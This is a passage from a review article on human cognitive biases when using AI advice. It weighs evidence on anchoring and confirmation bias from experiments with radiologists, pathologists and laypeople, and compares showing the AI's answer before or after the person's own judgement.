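| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | About 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by AI confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by AI confidence, with the confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

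Seeing the AI's answer changed people's decisions. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who saw its answer were right only 36% to 44% of the time, compared with 62% for people without it. Lack of time doesn't explain the gap, because the two groups whose time depended on the AI's confidence had 25 seconds on those cases, the same as the group without AI.

The results give little support to the idea that more time reduces anchoring. People who had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases but did not know why were hardly more accurate on the AI's errors than people who had about 18 seconds. On the high-confidence cases, where they had only 10 seconds, they agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups. Based on the first experiment, we would expect them to agree more often than those groups. Rastogi and colleagues think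 this group may have come to distrust the AI because they always had the longer time on its weaker predictions.

Only the group that saw the AI's confidence did noticeably better when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. As Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge, their design cannot separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the label. The label "low" is also information about the AI, so anyone deferring for good reasons should defer less after reading it.

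### Collins's objection

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins (2025) argues that these experiments don't show anchoring bias. Any influence from a random wheel is a mistake, but an AI that is right more often than chance provides information, so ignoring it completely would also be a mistake. The group without AI shows what people do when the advice has no influence. Comparing it with the other groups therefore shows that the advice had an effect, but not that the effect was too large.

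The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases confirmed it. Collins describes this figure as a prior, a starting belief that later evidence should change only gradually. If his child claimed to have a normal coin and then tossed two heads, he would still think the coin was probably fair. An accuracy of 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1 that a prediction is right, while the 58.3% accuracy of the predictions shown in the first experiment means odds of only 1.4 to 1. In the formula that Rastogi and colleagues propose, turning odds of 1.4 into odds of 5.7 takes an exponent, β, of about 5. A participant who believed the researchers would therefore appear to have a very strong anchoring bias without having made any error of reasoning.

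The objection also extends to the remedies. Collins observes that in the second experiment, whatever made people less likely to accept wrong predictions also made them less likely to accept right ones. The overall accuracy figures broadly support him. The AI was wrong on ten of the 20 low-confidence cases, and those ten made up a quarter of the test. The group that saw the AI's confidence was about seven percentage points more accurate on them than the other groups with AI, which should have raised its overall accuracy by almost two points. Its overall accuracy was only 0.7 points higher, so it was probably less accurate on the other cases, although differences this small may be due to chance.

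Finally, Collins argues that people usually adjust too much. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people could start from a statistical model's forecasts and alter them. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the model alone. Those who could change ten of the forecasts by any amount made them worse. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He suspects that if the AI had really been 85% accurate, researchers would have complained that people were anchoring too little.

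### The best reply

Collins is right about these two experiments, since believing a false accuracy figure is not a bias. But he treats the evidence and the advice as separate inputs, and the advice may change how a person reads the evidence, as selective accessibility predicts. If the program's answer of "no fracture" makes a doctor see a faint crack as a shadow, the doctor counts that answer twice, once as advice and again through a distorted reading of the image.

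In the earlier wrist example, double counting could change the patient's treatment. When the 85% program displayed "no fracture", the chance of a fracture was still 41%. That is well above the one-in-six threshold for treating when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so the patient should get a cast. But if the program's answer also makes the doctor see the image as neutral, the chance appears to be only 15%, and the patient goes home without a cast. The bias causes harm even though the program is accurate and the doctor trusts it to the right degree.

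Even if people adjust too far from AI advice on average, they can still give it too much weight when their own evidence is better. Much of the evidence for underuse also comes from AI-follow studies, where people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and that answer may itself act as an anchor. One example is the low rates at which people accepted correct advice in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The Dietvorst data are a better guide to AI-first display because participants started from the model's numbers. Some of them still moved too far from those numbers, so seeing the AI's answer first doesn't always lead to insufficient adjustment.

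This reply shows only that anchoring bias is possible. Research in general psychology has found that anchors affect people who have been told to disregard them, which makes the bias plausible, but that research was not about AI advice.

### What an experiment needs to show

To show that an AI's answer biases people, an experiment needs either a benchmark for how much the answer should influence them or an answer they know is uninformative.

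For numerical estimates, the benchmark can be a simple formula. Researchers often measure influence by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's initial judgement to the AI's answer that the person moves. Someone who first says 20, sees 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If neither side tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the final judgement most accurate is

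(person's typical error)² / ((person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²)

If the person and the AI typically make errors of the same size, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, it is 0.8. The formula for the best weight changes when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Participants can be expected to find this weight only if they are given truthful information about the AI's accuracy.

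Psychologists who study anchoring use almost the same measure. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a procedure in which people first estimate a quantity, such as the number of babies born per day in France. The anchor is their own estimate multiplied by a preset number between 0.2 and 1.8. They say whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, then estimate again. Their score is how far they moved toward the anchor, as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. A score of 0.4 indicates bias because the anchor contains no new information, whereas a weight of 0.4 on advice from a good AI could be too low.

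The other approach is to remove the information from the advice. Researchers could tell doctors that the program's answers in one part of a study are random, then check whether those answers still affect their readings. The student experiment didn't test this, because participants couldn't tell which predictions had been flipped. Hospitals would never display random answers, however, so a bias found this way might be smaller or larger with real advice. Researchers could get closer to real use by asking doctors to describe details of the X-ray, such as whether a certain edge is smooth, with and without an answer on screen. If the descriptions are less accurate when the answer is shown, it has distorted the reading itself.

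Comparing AI-first with AI-follow is a partial substitute. People get the same information in both, so a difference in their final judgements shows that order matters, but not which order gives the AI's advice the appropriate influence.

### Estimating tumour cells

A study in pathology, the examination of tissue for disease, comes closer to a fair test. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 experts, most of them pathologists with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The second round was AI-first, and the first round supplied the unaided judgements that AI-first studies usually lack. The AI was a working system, so its errors were genuine. It was very accurate on about half of the images and much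 less accurate on the rest. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count harmful changes, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, and called an estimate correct if it was on the right side of the threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert went from correct to incorrect when the AI was also incorrect. In another 29, an expert went from incorrect to correct when the AI was also correct.

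Rosbach and colleagues describe the 7% as automation bias, but the figure doesn't measure whether the experts had skipped their own checks. It is also a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. The share would be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong, the only ones in which this error can occur. A change from 26% to 24% also counts as much as a change from 60% to 10%.

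To measure anchoring, the paper uses a statistical model that predicts an expert's assisted estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, which the paper calls moderate anchoring. According to the paper, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, so the AI's advice influenced the experts more than advice usually does. But the paper also cites a weight of about 0.5 as rational for independent advice, and by this benchmark the experts gave the AI slightly too little weight.

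The experts also used the advice selectively. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions, but to do that the experts would have had to know which suggestions were inaccurate.

Another problem is that every expert worked alone first and with the AI second. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 harmful changes might have happened without the AI. The weights may also overstate the AI's influence. If experts ignored the AI completely, were about as accurate as it was, and made unrelated errors in the two rounds, the statistical model would still give the AI a weight of almost 0.5, because their second estimates and the AI's would both tend to be near the true percentage. Real experts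 probably repeat many of their errors, which would make this false weight smaller. A control group that read the images twice without the AI would show how large it is.

#### Time pressure

Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (28 percentage points compared with 19), but with so few cases and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be chance.

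The weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and a second measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring. But the countdown also made the experts less accurate on their own, so they should have given the AI more weight. If the AI's typical error equalled the experts' unhurried error of 13.6 points, the benchmark formula would give a best weight of 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. That increase of 0.06 is about as large as the measured increases, so reasoned deference could explain the effect of time pressure without any anchoring bias.

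## Confirmation bias: why people keep their first answer

The main evidence for the claim that AI-follow display invites confirmation bias is that people seldom change an answer they have recorded, as with the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Whether keeping an answer is evidence of confirmation bias depends on how the bias is defined.

Psychologists first studied confirmation bias with a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. The rule was only that the numbers increase. A student who suspected "intervals of two" could try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times without learning that this was wrong. Trying 1, 2,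 10 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule but would still get a "yes".

Wason had asked the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Six got it right at the first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced one. The six had tried eight sets on average, most of which conflicted with ideas they had written down, while the 22 had tried fewer than four, most of which fitted their ideas. After Wason told students their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of cases.

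*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the research, recounts N. E. Wetherick's early objection to Wason's experiments, in which participants tried to discover a rule for number sequences. A participant who writes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "intervals of two" or rule out "even numbers", and the sequence alone doesn't show which. Wason replied with further data in which many participants showed no grasp of falsification. Experiments on whether people follow AI advice have the same problem, because an unchanged answer looks the same whatever the person's reason for keeping it.

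### Search, reading and weighting

Nickerson uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, usually without noticing. A lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose is doing something else. The bias can enter at three points:

- Search: people look mainly for support. In experiments by Mark Snyder and colleagues, participants who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert tended to ask questions where a "yes" would count strongly for extroversion and a "no" only weakly against it. A doctor who has recorded "fracture" might look again only at the spot where the crack seemed to be.
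- Reading: people see unclear evidence as support. John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same video of a child taking a test. The group that believed she came from a privileged background rated her ability above her school grade, and the group that believed the opposite rated it below. The doctor might take a faint line for a crack.
- Weighting: people understand the contrary evidence but give it too little weight. In an experiment by Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme, participants saw 60 coloured chips, one at a time, and judged which of two urns they came from. The first 30 favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other equally strongly, yet participants still leaned towards the first. The doctor might notice smooth edges in a second view of the wrist and make little of them.

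Rastogi and colleagues model confirmation bias as an exponent above 1 on the prior odds, so their formula covers only how heavily people weight a starting belief. A doctor who searches for evidence or reads it selectively changes the evidence ratio, and that bias would not appear in the exponent.

Another experiment in Nickerson's review suggests that asking people for an answer too soon can make it harder for them to reach the right one. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people a blurred picture that gradually came into focus, and asked them at each stage what it was. People who had formed an idea from the blurred version often kept it even when the picture was sharp enough for someone seeing it for the first time to recognise. A doctor who has to record an initial judgement after a quick glance may have similar difficulty.

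Healthcare guidance sometimes defines confirmation bias more narrowly. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* uses "confirmation bias" only for uncritically accepting AI advice that agrees with the clinician's intuition, and "rejection bias" for rejecting contrary advice without due consideration. By that definition, keeping a first answer against the AI's advice would not be confirmation bias.

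### What a kept answer can mean

A low revision rate may mean only that the person and the AI mostly agreed. The switch rate avoids this problem, but a low switch rate still has several possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

| Why the doctor keeps "fracture" | What we should then observe |
|---|---|
| Justified confidence | The answers that the doctor keeps are mostly right, and the doctor switches more often for a program known to be better |
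| Discounting: the doctor knows their own reasons but not the program's | The doctor refuses too much good advice, with or without a recorded answer, and good explanations help |
| Commitment to a recorded answer | The doctor is less reluctant after forming an answer privately than after entering it |
| Effort of reopening the case | The doctor switches more when the stakes are high or a second look is quick |
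| Not reading the advice | The doctor barely looks at it and hardly ever switches, whether the program is right or wrong |
| Confirmation bias | The doctor searches, reads or weighs the same new evidence differently from a colleague who gave the opposite first answer |

### Do people read the advice?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare types of explanation, but discovered that participants often hardly looked at them. The 283 participants in their analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would drop out. For each student, they saw a table of grades, family background and debts, submitted a prediction, saw the AI's answer, and then submitted a final prediction. About a quarter saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or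 a text.

In one round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to pick the incorrect option, which the AI had advised against. Of those who saw this test, 87% failed it. Some may have read the instruction and refused to enter an answer they knew to be wrong, but the timings also suggest skimming, since participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

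However, this doesn't explain why people keep their answers. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. Across the experiment, participants spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. When it disagreed, they switched 43% of the time. They evidently noticed most disagreements, even if they did not study the reasons. They also switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), which they could not have done if they had ignored the advice.

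Participants may have spent the extra time on contrary advice considering it with an open mind or searching it for flaws. Nickerson reports that people are more likely to question information that conflicts with their beliefs than information that fits them, but viewing times don't show how participants used the extra time.

Participants changed their answers more often when they saw longer explanations. Compared with no explanation, bar charts raised the odds of a switch about fivefold and texts more than sixfold, although both estimates are very uncertain, with confidence intervals from below 2 to above 20. However, participants with no previous experience of AI who saw texts switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%).

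#### Confidence or attachment?

Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% at the end. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, so always accepting its answer would have brought them to about 73%. They came close to that while keeping more than half of the answers the AI disagreed with, which makes it hard to argue that keeping an answer is itself a sign of bias. Still, they left half of their correctable mistakes uncorrected. They received no feedback after each case, so they had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was.

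The longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch. First choices were right about 65% of the time whether people took under two seconds or over twenty, so justified confidence may not fully explain this pattern. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to choices they had thought about in detail. However, people may have needed the extra time to reach the same accuracy on harder cases, so differences in difficulty could confound this comparison.

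### Knowing one's own reasons

In research on human advice, a well-established explanation for why people keep their own view is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) gives this explanation and calls the result egocentric discounting. The doctor remembers seeing a dark line and a swollen wrist, but the program reports only "no fracture", so the doctor's own answer seems better supported even if the program is more often right.

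Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, compared people who had their own reasons for an estimate with people who had none. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group entered an estimate, saw five estimates drawn at random from other people, and could then revise their own. The other group saw six such estimates, with a letter in place of the food's name.

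The first group kept its initial estimate in 52.5% of cases. The advice reduced its average error from 91 calories to 76, but the group that didn't know what it was judging had an average error of only 66. A plain average of the six estimates would have reduced the error to 55 in either group. Justified confidence can't explain this loss, because the advisers were as accurate as the participants on average, so a person's own estimate deserved about one-sixth of the weight.

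In a second study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, nobody recorded an initial estimate, and the groups differed only in whether they knew the name of the food. The average errors were again 76 and 66, so people used the advice poorly even without a recorded answer to defend. This doesn't rule out commitment as a cause in AI-follow, since a radiologist who has signed a report has more to defend than a student guessing calories. But it suggests that no longer asking for a first answer would not by itself make people use advice well, because they form a view anyway.

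If people discount advice because they don't know the adviser's reasons, explanations should reduce the discounting, but the evidence is mixed. The texts and bar charts in the dropout experiment increased switching, but *'Just like I thought'*, a study of police officers, found that explanations had no effect on trust in an AI's recommendations. The officers followed recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. A list of influential facts may not resemble the reasons people remember having for their own answers.

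Habitual caution towards advisers may also be reasonable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, points out that participants would earn more by taking more advice in these experiments, where the advisers are honest, but that being too trusting can have very bad outcomes outside the laboratory. When an AI has a known error rate, a person can check whether this caution is useful.

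### The first answer as an anchor

A person's initial judgement can act as a self-generated anchor, a value that the person produces and then adjusts too little. If it works this way, people using AI-follow still anchor, but on their own answer instead of the AI's. "Confirmation bias" and "insufficient adjustment from one's first answer" may then describe the same behaviour.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this over time in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, published online in October 2025. In six studies of three sessions each, people rated companies' credit, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their ratings. When the advice was further from their first rating, people were more inclined to revise, but they moved a smaller share of the distance towards the advice. The effect also depended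 on their experience with the task.

*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference paper by the same team, describes the method in more detail. Each of the 257 participants, business students in South Korea, rated 30 companies on a 20-grade scale. To revise a rating, they first had to answer "yes" when asked whether they would accept the AI's advice and change their estimate. They answered "yes" in about a third of the 7,710 decisions. The question may have discouraged small changes, which would fit the explanation based on effort, but the researchers did not vary how much effort a revision took. The dropout experiment didn't vary effort either, and everyone in it had to submit a second choice anyway.

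Moving a smaller share of the way towards more distant advice is a better sign of bias than making few revisions. If the person and the AI make errors of a typical size, the best weight on the AI's advice is the same whether it is two grades away or ten. A person who gives distant advice less weight therefore seems to be relying too much on the first estimate. This could also be reasonable, though, because very distant advice may be a sign that the AI has made an unusually large error.

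#### Several anchors at once

In some of these studies, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. This made their first estimates less similar to the AI's advice. But when that score was close to the advice, participants moved further towards the AI. According to *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' plain-language account for the Journal of Management Studies, people fell back on their intuition when the two sources conflicted.

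The researchers call last year's score a second anchor, but it is also evidence. A company's credit rarely changes completely in a year, so if last year's score is close to the AI's advice, that is a good reason to trust the advice more. Similarly, the doctor in the running example would be right to take "no fracture" more seriously if a colleague's earlier report said the same. Extra information can make people rely less on their first answer, but this is a second bias only if they change their answer more than the information justifies.

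Participants' first estimates also moved closer to the AI's advice over the sessions, at least when they had no previous-year score. In AI-follow, recording an answer first is supposed to preserve an independent view, but after months with the same program, the doctor may have learned to predict what it will display. Accuracy improves if the doctor has learned a good way to read X-rays from the program, but if the doctor has also learned to miss the same things, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that both are right.

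A person's own anchor may still be better than someone else's because it contains information from the case. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) ran five studies comparing people who received advice before forming an opinion with people who judged first. Those who received advice first tended to adjust away from it and gave fewer estimates close to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Some Advice on Advice*, those who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, and either order was better than no advice.

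### Trust in advice that agrees

Several studies have looked for confirmation bias by testing whether people favour AI advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their own diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

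An unbiased person would also show some of this difference. In the running example, the 85% program is right 93% of the time when it agrees with the doctor and 71% when it doesn't, so the doctor ought to trust it more when it agrees. An experiment can show confirmation bias only if it finds a gap in trust larger than the gap in the program's actual accuracy, which is 22 points in this example.

The same applies to false confirmation, Rosenbacke's term for errors in which wrong AI advice reinforces a wrong human judgement. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The harm is real, but even a perfectly rational doctor would rarely reverse a diagnosis because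 a competent adviser agreed with it. The cause may be that the doctor and the program make the same errors, or that a chatbot repeats a guess that the doctor has given it.

#### Does nearby advice get more weight?

Rosbach and colleagues analysed the tumour-cell experiment for confirmation bias. They first showed that the further an expert's initial, unaided estimate was from the AI's, the further the expert's final estimate was from it too. As they recognise, this pattern can arise without confirmation bias. Someone who always moves 40% of the way to the AI's estimate ends up 6 points from it when the initial gap was 10, and 18 points when the gap was 30.

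They then compared the weights experts gave to each source. When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's own, the AI had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.25. When the gap was larger, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. This comparison is closer to a test of biased weighting because it measures whether experts give the same adviser more weight when it agrees with them.

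But the two sets of cases also differ in how they were selected. Both included only final estimates that were wrong by more than five points, so the researchers chose cases partly by their outcome. In the nearby group, the AI's estimate also had to be wrong by more than five points, and all three estimates had to be on the same side of the truth. These filters alone can produce a difference in weights. It is also hard to tell which of two estimates the final one follows when the two are always close together.

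Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied on the AI more overall under time pressure, but their tendency to follow advice close to their own estimates was weaker. The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen this confirmation bias. Hurried experts may have had less time to form a view of their own for the advice to confirm.

### Searching for what the AI named

People can also show confirmation bias towards an answer someone else suggested. Snyder's participants had no opinion about the stranger until the researchers suggested one, and they still asked questions that favoured it. Under AI-first display, a doctor who searches the X-ray for a crack because the program reported a fracture is testing the program's hypothesis, and may do so as selectively as Wason's students tested theirs.

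Confirmation bias overlaps with the selective accessibility account of anchoring, and the same behaviour can fit either label. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, imagine a radiologist who notices suspicious spikes around a breast lesion, sees that an AI has given it a low malignancy score, and then disregards the spikes. They call this anchoring. It is an equally good example of biased weighting, because the radiologist favours the AI's score and discounts the evidence against it.

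Eye tracking directly measures where people look for evidence. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI. The mammograms came from 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without it. According to *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus*, a news summary, radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious regions and less on the rest of the breast, but covered as much of the image as they did without it. Looking longer at suspicious regions is sensible if the AI is good at finding them, so this shows that the AI directed their search rather than biased it.

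In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, the median share of cancers that mammogram readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for shorter periods. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience.

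The AI's answer clearly affected how these readers looked at the images, not just how they weighed what they saw. But fewer and shorter looks fit automation bias better than confirmation bias, because the readers seem to have checked less rather than searched for support. To separate the two, researchers could have an AI mark a harmless area as suspicious. A reader with automation bias would accept the mark without much inspection, whereas one with confirmation bias would inspect the area closely and report signs of cancer that readers without the mark do not see.

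## Experiments that show the AI's answer before or after the person's

Researchers can test the effect of timing by giving two groups the same cases and the same AI answers. The AI-first group sees the AI's answer before making a judgement, while the AI-follow group sees it after making an initial judgement. If seeing the AI's answer first causes anchoring, the AI-first group should follow the AI more often, including when the AI is wrong. That group's final judgements may still be as good or better, depending on how often the AI is right.

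### Veterinary radiologists and the 60% flag

The main evidence comes from *Who Goes First?*, in which 19 veterinary radiologists completed the task, 11 in the AI-first group and 8 in the AI-follow group. They marked 33 possible findings as present or absent on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Fogliato and colleagues favoured images on which earlier radiologists had disagreed, and counted a finding as present if at least half of those radiologists had reported it. By that standard, about 7% of the findings were present. The AI tool showed a likelihood for every finding and flagged those at 60% or more with a red triangle. The AI-follow group recorded their answers for each image before clicking a button to reveal the likelihoods and flags.

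| | AI-first | AI-follow |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgements that matched the AI's answer | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in reporting at the 60% threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The agreement rates are hard to interpret because few findings were present. The AI flagged 11% of the possible findings, so a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" would have matched the AI 89% of the time. That radiologist would also have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group.

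The jump at the threshold is more informative. The AI rates a finding at 59% as almost as likely as one at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists responded only to the X-ray and the displayed likelihood, the share of findings they reported should rise smoothly as the likelihood rises. A jump at 60% suggests that the flag itself changed their answers. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study rules with a sharp cut-off. In the raw data, the AI-first group reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The AI-follow group reported 25% and 40%.

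This is better evidence of anchoring than a high agreement rate. The flag adds almost no information for someone who can read the likelihood next to it, so it is close to the uninformative answer that a test of anchoring needs. A radiologist who deferred to the AI for good reasons would treat likelihoods of 59% and 61% nearly alike. The AI-follow group revised so few answers that part of its 11-point jump was probably there before anyone saw a flag. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of showing flags early.

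Flags may also work by directing attention. Radiologists had 33 findings to check, with "no" already filled in, so a red triangle could remind them to look for something they would otherwise have skipped. Participants said the AI helped most with minor or incidental findings, and the gap between the groups was largest for those findings. For flagged findings that did not need immediate care, the AI-first group reported 76% and the AI-follow group 65%. For critical ones, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this comparison only after seeing the main results, so the comparison needs to be repeated in another study.

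The sample is also small. The 19 radiologists made about 25,000 judgements, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, and two or three people who report findings freely could shift a group's average. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. They also accepted results as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%. The evidence for a difference is much stronger for the threshold jump (p < 0.01) than for flagged findings (p = 0.07).

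#### Were they right to keep their answers?

Radiologists in the AI-follow group, who saw the AI's answer after giving their own, changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The published rates allow a rough check on whether they were wrong to keep the rest of the differing answers.

At the end, the average AI-follow radiologist disagreed with the AI about some 145 findings. About 50 of these were findings that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not reported. The radiologist missed only about 15 findings in total, so at most 15 or so of these flags were right, and the radiologist was right to ignore at least 70% of them. The other 95 or so were findings that the radiologist had reported and the AI had not flagged. The AI missed only about 16 findings in total, so at least 78 of these reports were wrong by the majority standard.

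The radiologists were therefore mostly right to resist the AI when it flagged something and mostly wrong when it did not. Yet 47 of their 70 changes added a flagged finding, and only 18 removed an unflagged one. The effort of reopening a case might explain this imbalance, because a red triangle marks a possible omission but nothing on the screen marks a possible false alarm. A general preference for one's own answers does not explain it. The majority standard is uncertain because the earlier radiologists agreed only weakly.

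Making people answer first did not noticeably slow them down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied widely. The AI-first group seems to have taken disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the AI-follow group. They also called the AI useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% in the AI-follow group, but there were so few participants that this difference could be due to chance.

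### Why less overreliance can mean lower accuracy

The AI-first group followed the AI more often than the AI-follow group, which answered before seeing the AI's answer, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the AI was right on these findings, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the AI-follow group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the groups were right 62% and 66% of the time. Answering first therefore reduced overreliance by four percentage points and acceptance of correct answers by two. With these differences, answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases, and across all findings it was wrong in 6%.

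The running example shows how this works in general. Suppose that the doctor is right about 70% of wrist X-rays, and that a change from AI-first to AI-follow makes the doctor ten percentage points less likely to adopt the program's answer when it differs from the doctor's own. The drop is the same whether the program is right or wrong. Assuming independent errors, this is what happens over 1,000 X-rays:

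| Program's accuracy | Mistakes the doctor no longer corrects | Right answers the doctor no longer abandons | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 28 | +1 point |
| 70% | 21 | 21 | None |
| 85% | 25.5 | 10.5 | −1.5 points |

Only the 85% program is right on 255 X-rays and only the doctor on 105, so a ten-point drop in switching loses 25.5 corrections and prevents 10.5 mistakes. For yes-or-no questions, the change in accuracy always equals the drop in switching multiplied by the difference in accuracy (the person's minus the AI's), even when their errors are related.

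A design that makes people less inclined to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are will lower their accuracy, unless it also helps them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment on how to present and explain AI advice, the conditions changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

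### Laypeople judging defendants and borrowers

Earlier experiments with laypeople gave mixed results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and to assess loan applicants. An algorithm supplied a risk estimate. Participants in the release task were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the estimate, though *Who Goes First?* describes the overall gain from this order as marginal. In every arrangement, participants could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, and did not adjust their reliance to the algorithm's performance. A similar experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in 2021 detected neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy between the two orders, but a 2021 study of cognitive forcing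 by Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance when people answered first.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) reported a larger effect in two experiments on criminal cases. Participants read witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. In one step, they gave their own judgement with no AI answer on screen. In the other, they saw a fictitious AI's assessment, "high" or "low" probability of guilt, and could confirm or modify it. One group did the AI step first and the other second.

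In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants, and the AI contradicted the witnesses in one case. In that case, 37% of those who saw the AI's answer first judged accurately, compared with 66% of those who made their own judgement first. The AI was right in the other two cases, and 63% of those who saw its answer first judged both accurately, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it.

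Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice reduces accuracy more when people see it before making their own judgment. But the 66% accuracy figure comes from people who had not yet received any advice, so the comparison shows only that advice influences people, which would be true in any order. A test of timing has to compare the groups after both have seen the AI's answer. When participants confirmed or modified the AI's wrong assessment, 34% of the AI-first group and 43% of the AI-follow group were accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

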